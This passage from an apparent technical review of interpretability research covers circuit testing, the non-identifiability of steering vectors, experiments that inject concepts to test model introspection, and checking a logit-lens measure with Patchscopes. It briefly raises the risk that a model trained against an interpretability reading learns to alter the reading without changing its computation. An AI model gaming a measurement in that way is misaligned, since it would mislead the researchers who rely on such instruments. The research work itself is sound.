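The result also depends on how the prompt is changed. If the researcher replaces a name with a random one, the experiment tests how the model chooses Mary over an arbitrary name, which may involve different components from choosing Mary over John. Mueller and colleagues chose the logit difference based on earlier experiments but concede that "No choice of m [the metric] is perfect".

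Bayat Makou and colleagues show that the conclusion also depends on which connections the test keeps. They studied a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D and later must continue A B C with D. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed control, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models.

The researchers found no reliable evidence that the models use separate computations to copy rare and common tokens, although their test could have missed differences smaller than about one to three percentage points of accuracy. The circuits for different bands had different connections, and the circuits for rare tokens were larger. However, connections found with one band also helped with the others, and a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest.

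A common way of testing circuits would have hidden this. It keeps every outgoing connection of any component that is the source of a selected connection, even connections the search had rejected. This raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. To check their method, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two rules that relied on different components, and the method detected the difference.

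### Different steering vectors with similar effects

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) argues that making a model more honest by steering with an "honesty vector" does not show that the vector is the model's representation of honesty, because many other vectors would have the same effect.

Their argument uses a linear approximation. For a small steering vector *v*, the logits change by about *Jv*, where the matrix *J* gives the effect of each entry of the hidden state on each logit. The null space of *J* is the set of vectors v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0. Adding such a vector makes no difference, since

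J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv.

If a model's hidden state has three entries and its unembedding rows are (1, 1, 0) for "yes" and (0, 1, 0) for "no", steering with (1, 0, 0) raises the "yes" logit by 1 and leaves the "no" logit unchanged. Steering with (1, 0, 5) has the same effect on both logits, although the two vectors are almost at right angles. Unlike the output-preserving transformations described earlier, swapping one steering vector for the other requires no change to the model's weights.

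The algebra is correct, but real models may not have such a null space. *J* varies from prompt to prompt, so v₀ would have to lie in its null space for every prompt. The model also has far more logits than hidden state entries, so the shape of *J* does not guarantee a null space. The last layer normally has none, because the full set of logits determines the hidden state.

Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the null space from the activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations varied appreciably in only 57 to 63 of 4,096 dimensions. But they used 200 prompts, and 200 hidden states cannot span more than 200 dimensions. Also, a direction in which activations rarely vary could still affect the logits. They acknowledge that they did not verify that the directions with little variation match the directions that don't affect the logits.

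They then tested steering on Llama and Qwen2.5-3B for five traits, including formality and truthfulness, and scored the generated text with classifiers. They measured differences by Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and treated anything below 0.2 as negligible. Adding a random vector at right angles to the steering vector changed the scores by an average *d* of 0.119 in Llama and 0.131 in Qwen. The random vectors had length 1, so the test was demanding only if the steering vectors were not much longer.

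The researchers also compared steering vectors from two extraction methods. The vectors had cosine similarities between −0.54 and 0.32, but the trait scores differed by a *d* of at most about 0.25. Two vectors that both failed to change the trait would also produce similar scores, so the test needs a comparison with no steering. In a further test on different kinds of prompts, *d* reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. The researchers attribute this to the higher variance of the classifiers' scores, but higher variance would normally make *d* smaller.

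When the added vector was as long as the steering vector, it changed Qwen's logits 85% to 105% as much as steering had, and Llama's 54% to 84% as much. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that this change was smaller than the change from replacing the steering vector with a random one of equal length. In Qwen, it was 0.67 to 0.73 times as large. But we would expect a ratio of about 0.71 even if the logits were equally sensitive to every direction, because the replacement changes the hidden state by √2 times as much.

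The experiments therefore suggest that different vectors can produce similar trait scores, but not that they produce identical outputs. The similarity in scores still undermines inferring what a particular vector means from its trait score.

### Does the model notice, or just lean towards "yes"?

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) uses interventions to test introspection. Lindsey told Anthropic's Claude models that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into their activations. He then added a vector for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and asked whether the model detected an injected thought and what it was about. With the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models reported one.

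The "yes" is hard to interpret because injection can raise the logit of "yes" whatever the question. Victor Godet, a physicist, tested this in a November 2025 post, *Introspection or confusion?*. He used a 22-billion-parameter Mistral model and smaller Qwen and Llama models, and asked them to answer only "Yes" or "No". As a control, he applied the same injection but asked "Do you believe that 1+1=3?"

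As the injection grew stronger, the margin of "Yes" over "No" rose similarly for both questions. Godet attributes this to noise in the activations, which pushes the models' strong initial preference for "No" towards zero.

Comparing only the answers can make a general shift toward "Yes" look like introspection. Suppose the margin of "Yes" over "No" starts at −3 for the injection question and −8 for the arithmetic question, and the injection adds 5 to both. The model now answers "Yes" to the first and "No" to the second. Lindsey used control questions and found no increase in "yes" answers, but counting answers can miss a shift that leaves the margin below zero.

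Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, measured both shifts in Llama 3.1 8B at 40 combinations of layer and strength. The two shifts had a correlation of 0.999. They could correlate this closely even if the shift on the injection question were larger, but the average difference was only −0.006 logits, with a reported uncertainty of 0.033, so the rise in "yes" gave no evidence that this model detected the injection.

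The pattern is less uniform across models. *Introspection or entropy?* (2026) repeated the comparison in 14 open models and found an average difference of 0.013 logits, with an interval from −0.138 to 0.163. But individual models ranged from −2.83 to 4.14, so some may have had a specific response to the injection question even though the average was near zero.

The same post tested whether the bias is towards "yes" by asking questions with obvious "yes" answers, such as whether the Earth is round. In several models, injection moved these answers towards "no". That fits a general loss of confidence better than a bias towards "yes", though some models did not follow the pattern.

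### Asking what the concept was, and where

If a model must name the concept, it can't succeed by saying "yes" to everything. Lindsey's test required naming, but Godet's simplified version did not. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) scored detection and naming separately, using 821 concepts and two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B.

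| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest detection rate at any layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Highest rate of naming the concept | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False detections without an injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

When Qwen misidentified the concept, its answer was "apple" 74.8% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is.

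Qwen showed little general bias towards answering "yes", but on control questions closer to the test, it was as likely at many layers to report an injection in another model as in itself. Even at a layer and strength where it reported injections in itself more often, it reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of coherent trials. It reported an injection in itself at a higher rate than this, so the controls do not account for the whole effect.

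Steering can also produce a correct name directly. If the vector for "oceans" stays active while the model answers, it makes the word "oceans" more likely, whether or not the model detects the injection. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped steering Qwen before it began to answer, detection hardly changed, but the concept appeared in its answers much less often for injections in the later layers.

*Introspection or entropy?* tested the same issue by injecting one concept and asking about another. A model that can tell what was injected should answer "yes" more strongly to "Did you detect an injected thought about oceans?" after an injection of "oceans" than after one of "masquerades". None of the 14 models showed a significant difference. But this test kept the steering active while the model answered, which may have added enough noise to hide a weak signal.

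*Latent Introspection* (2026) avoids this by switching the steering off before the model answers. With a simple question, injecting a concept raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt also explained how a model might access its earlier hidden states, the probability after injection rose to 39.9%, while false positives increased by only 0.6 percentage points. The model's stored activations also retained information about which concept had been injected. Lederman and Mahowald object that information can persist without the model recognising it as an injected thought.

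Other tests require the model to locate the injection. Hahami and colleagues gave models several numbered sentences, injected a vector into one and asked for that sentence's number. A general bias towards answering "yes" cannot help a model on this test. With the best layer and injection strength, Llama 3.1 8B chose the right sentence about 88% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Godet wrote that small models' success on a similar test had "updated me quite a bit" towards thinking that they can introspect.

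But the best setting overstates how well the model does overall. In a version with ten sentences, the 8B model averaged 16.8% across layers and strengths, compared with 10% for guessing. On a second task, choosing which of two sentences had the stronger injection, it averaged 44.1%, below the 50% for guessing.

Locating an injection also does not show that the model monitors its own states, because the injected vector might draw the model's attention to one sentence and make that sentence's number a more likely answer. *Can LLMs Introspect?* adds a condition in which the prompt pushes the model towards a concept without injecting anything into its activations. Four open models often reported these trials as injections, even when told to distinguish the two. The models may therefore be reporting anything unusual, including an unusual prompt.

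### Checking one instrument with another

A score is especially hard to trust when researchers train a model to improve it. Deng (2026) faced this problem in *Wrong Before Right* with a measure based on the logit lens. He used pairs of prompts that differ in one detail, such as a negation, that reverses the right answer. At each layer, he subtracted the logit-lens margin for one prompt from the margin for the other. In many models, the difference favored the wrong answer in the middle layers and the right one at the end. Deng calls the largest such reversal the "wrong-dip".

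He then fine-tuned models with a penalty on wrong-direction margins in the middle layers. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the penalty reduced the dip on new examples from 0.487 to 0.143, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 0.652. Both methods gave perfect accuracy. But the penalty trained the model directly on the logit-lens reading, so the model might have learned to change the reading without changing what its later layers do with the hidden state.

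Deng therefore measured the dip again with Patchscopes, moving middle-layer hidden states into a neutral prompt and recording which answer they led the model to favour. This measure is causal, and the penalty did not directly train the model on it.

| Model | Untrained | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.129 | 0.360 | 0.043 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.230 | 0.378 | 0.068 |
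| Llama 3 8B | 0.049 | 0.021 | −0.061 |

The causal dip fell by 67% and 70% in the two Qwen models, so the improvement was not limited to the logit lens. In Llama, the logit lens showed a similar improvement, from 0.716 to 0.191, but patching showed almost no dip even before training. This suggests that the logit lens measurement greatly overstated the problem in Llama.

The two instruments are not fully independent, since both use the model's final layer to turn a hidden state into a preference between answers. Deng also compressed the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B after training, to test a consequence that neither instrument measures directly. The models trained with the penalty kept an average accuracy of 94.3%, compared with 87.2% after ordinary fine-tuning. They did better in all three training runs, and the difference was statistically significant in two.
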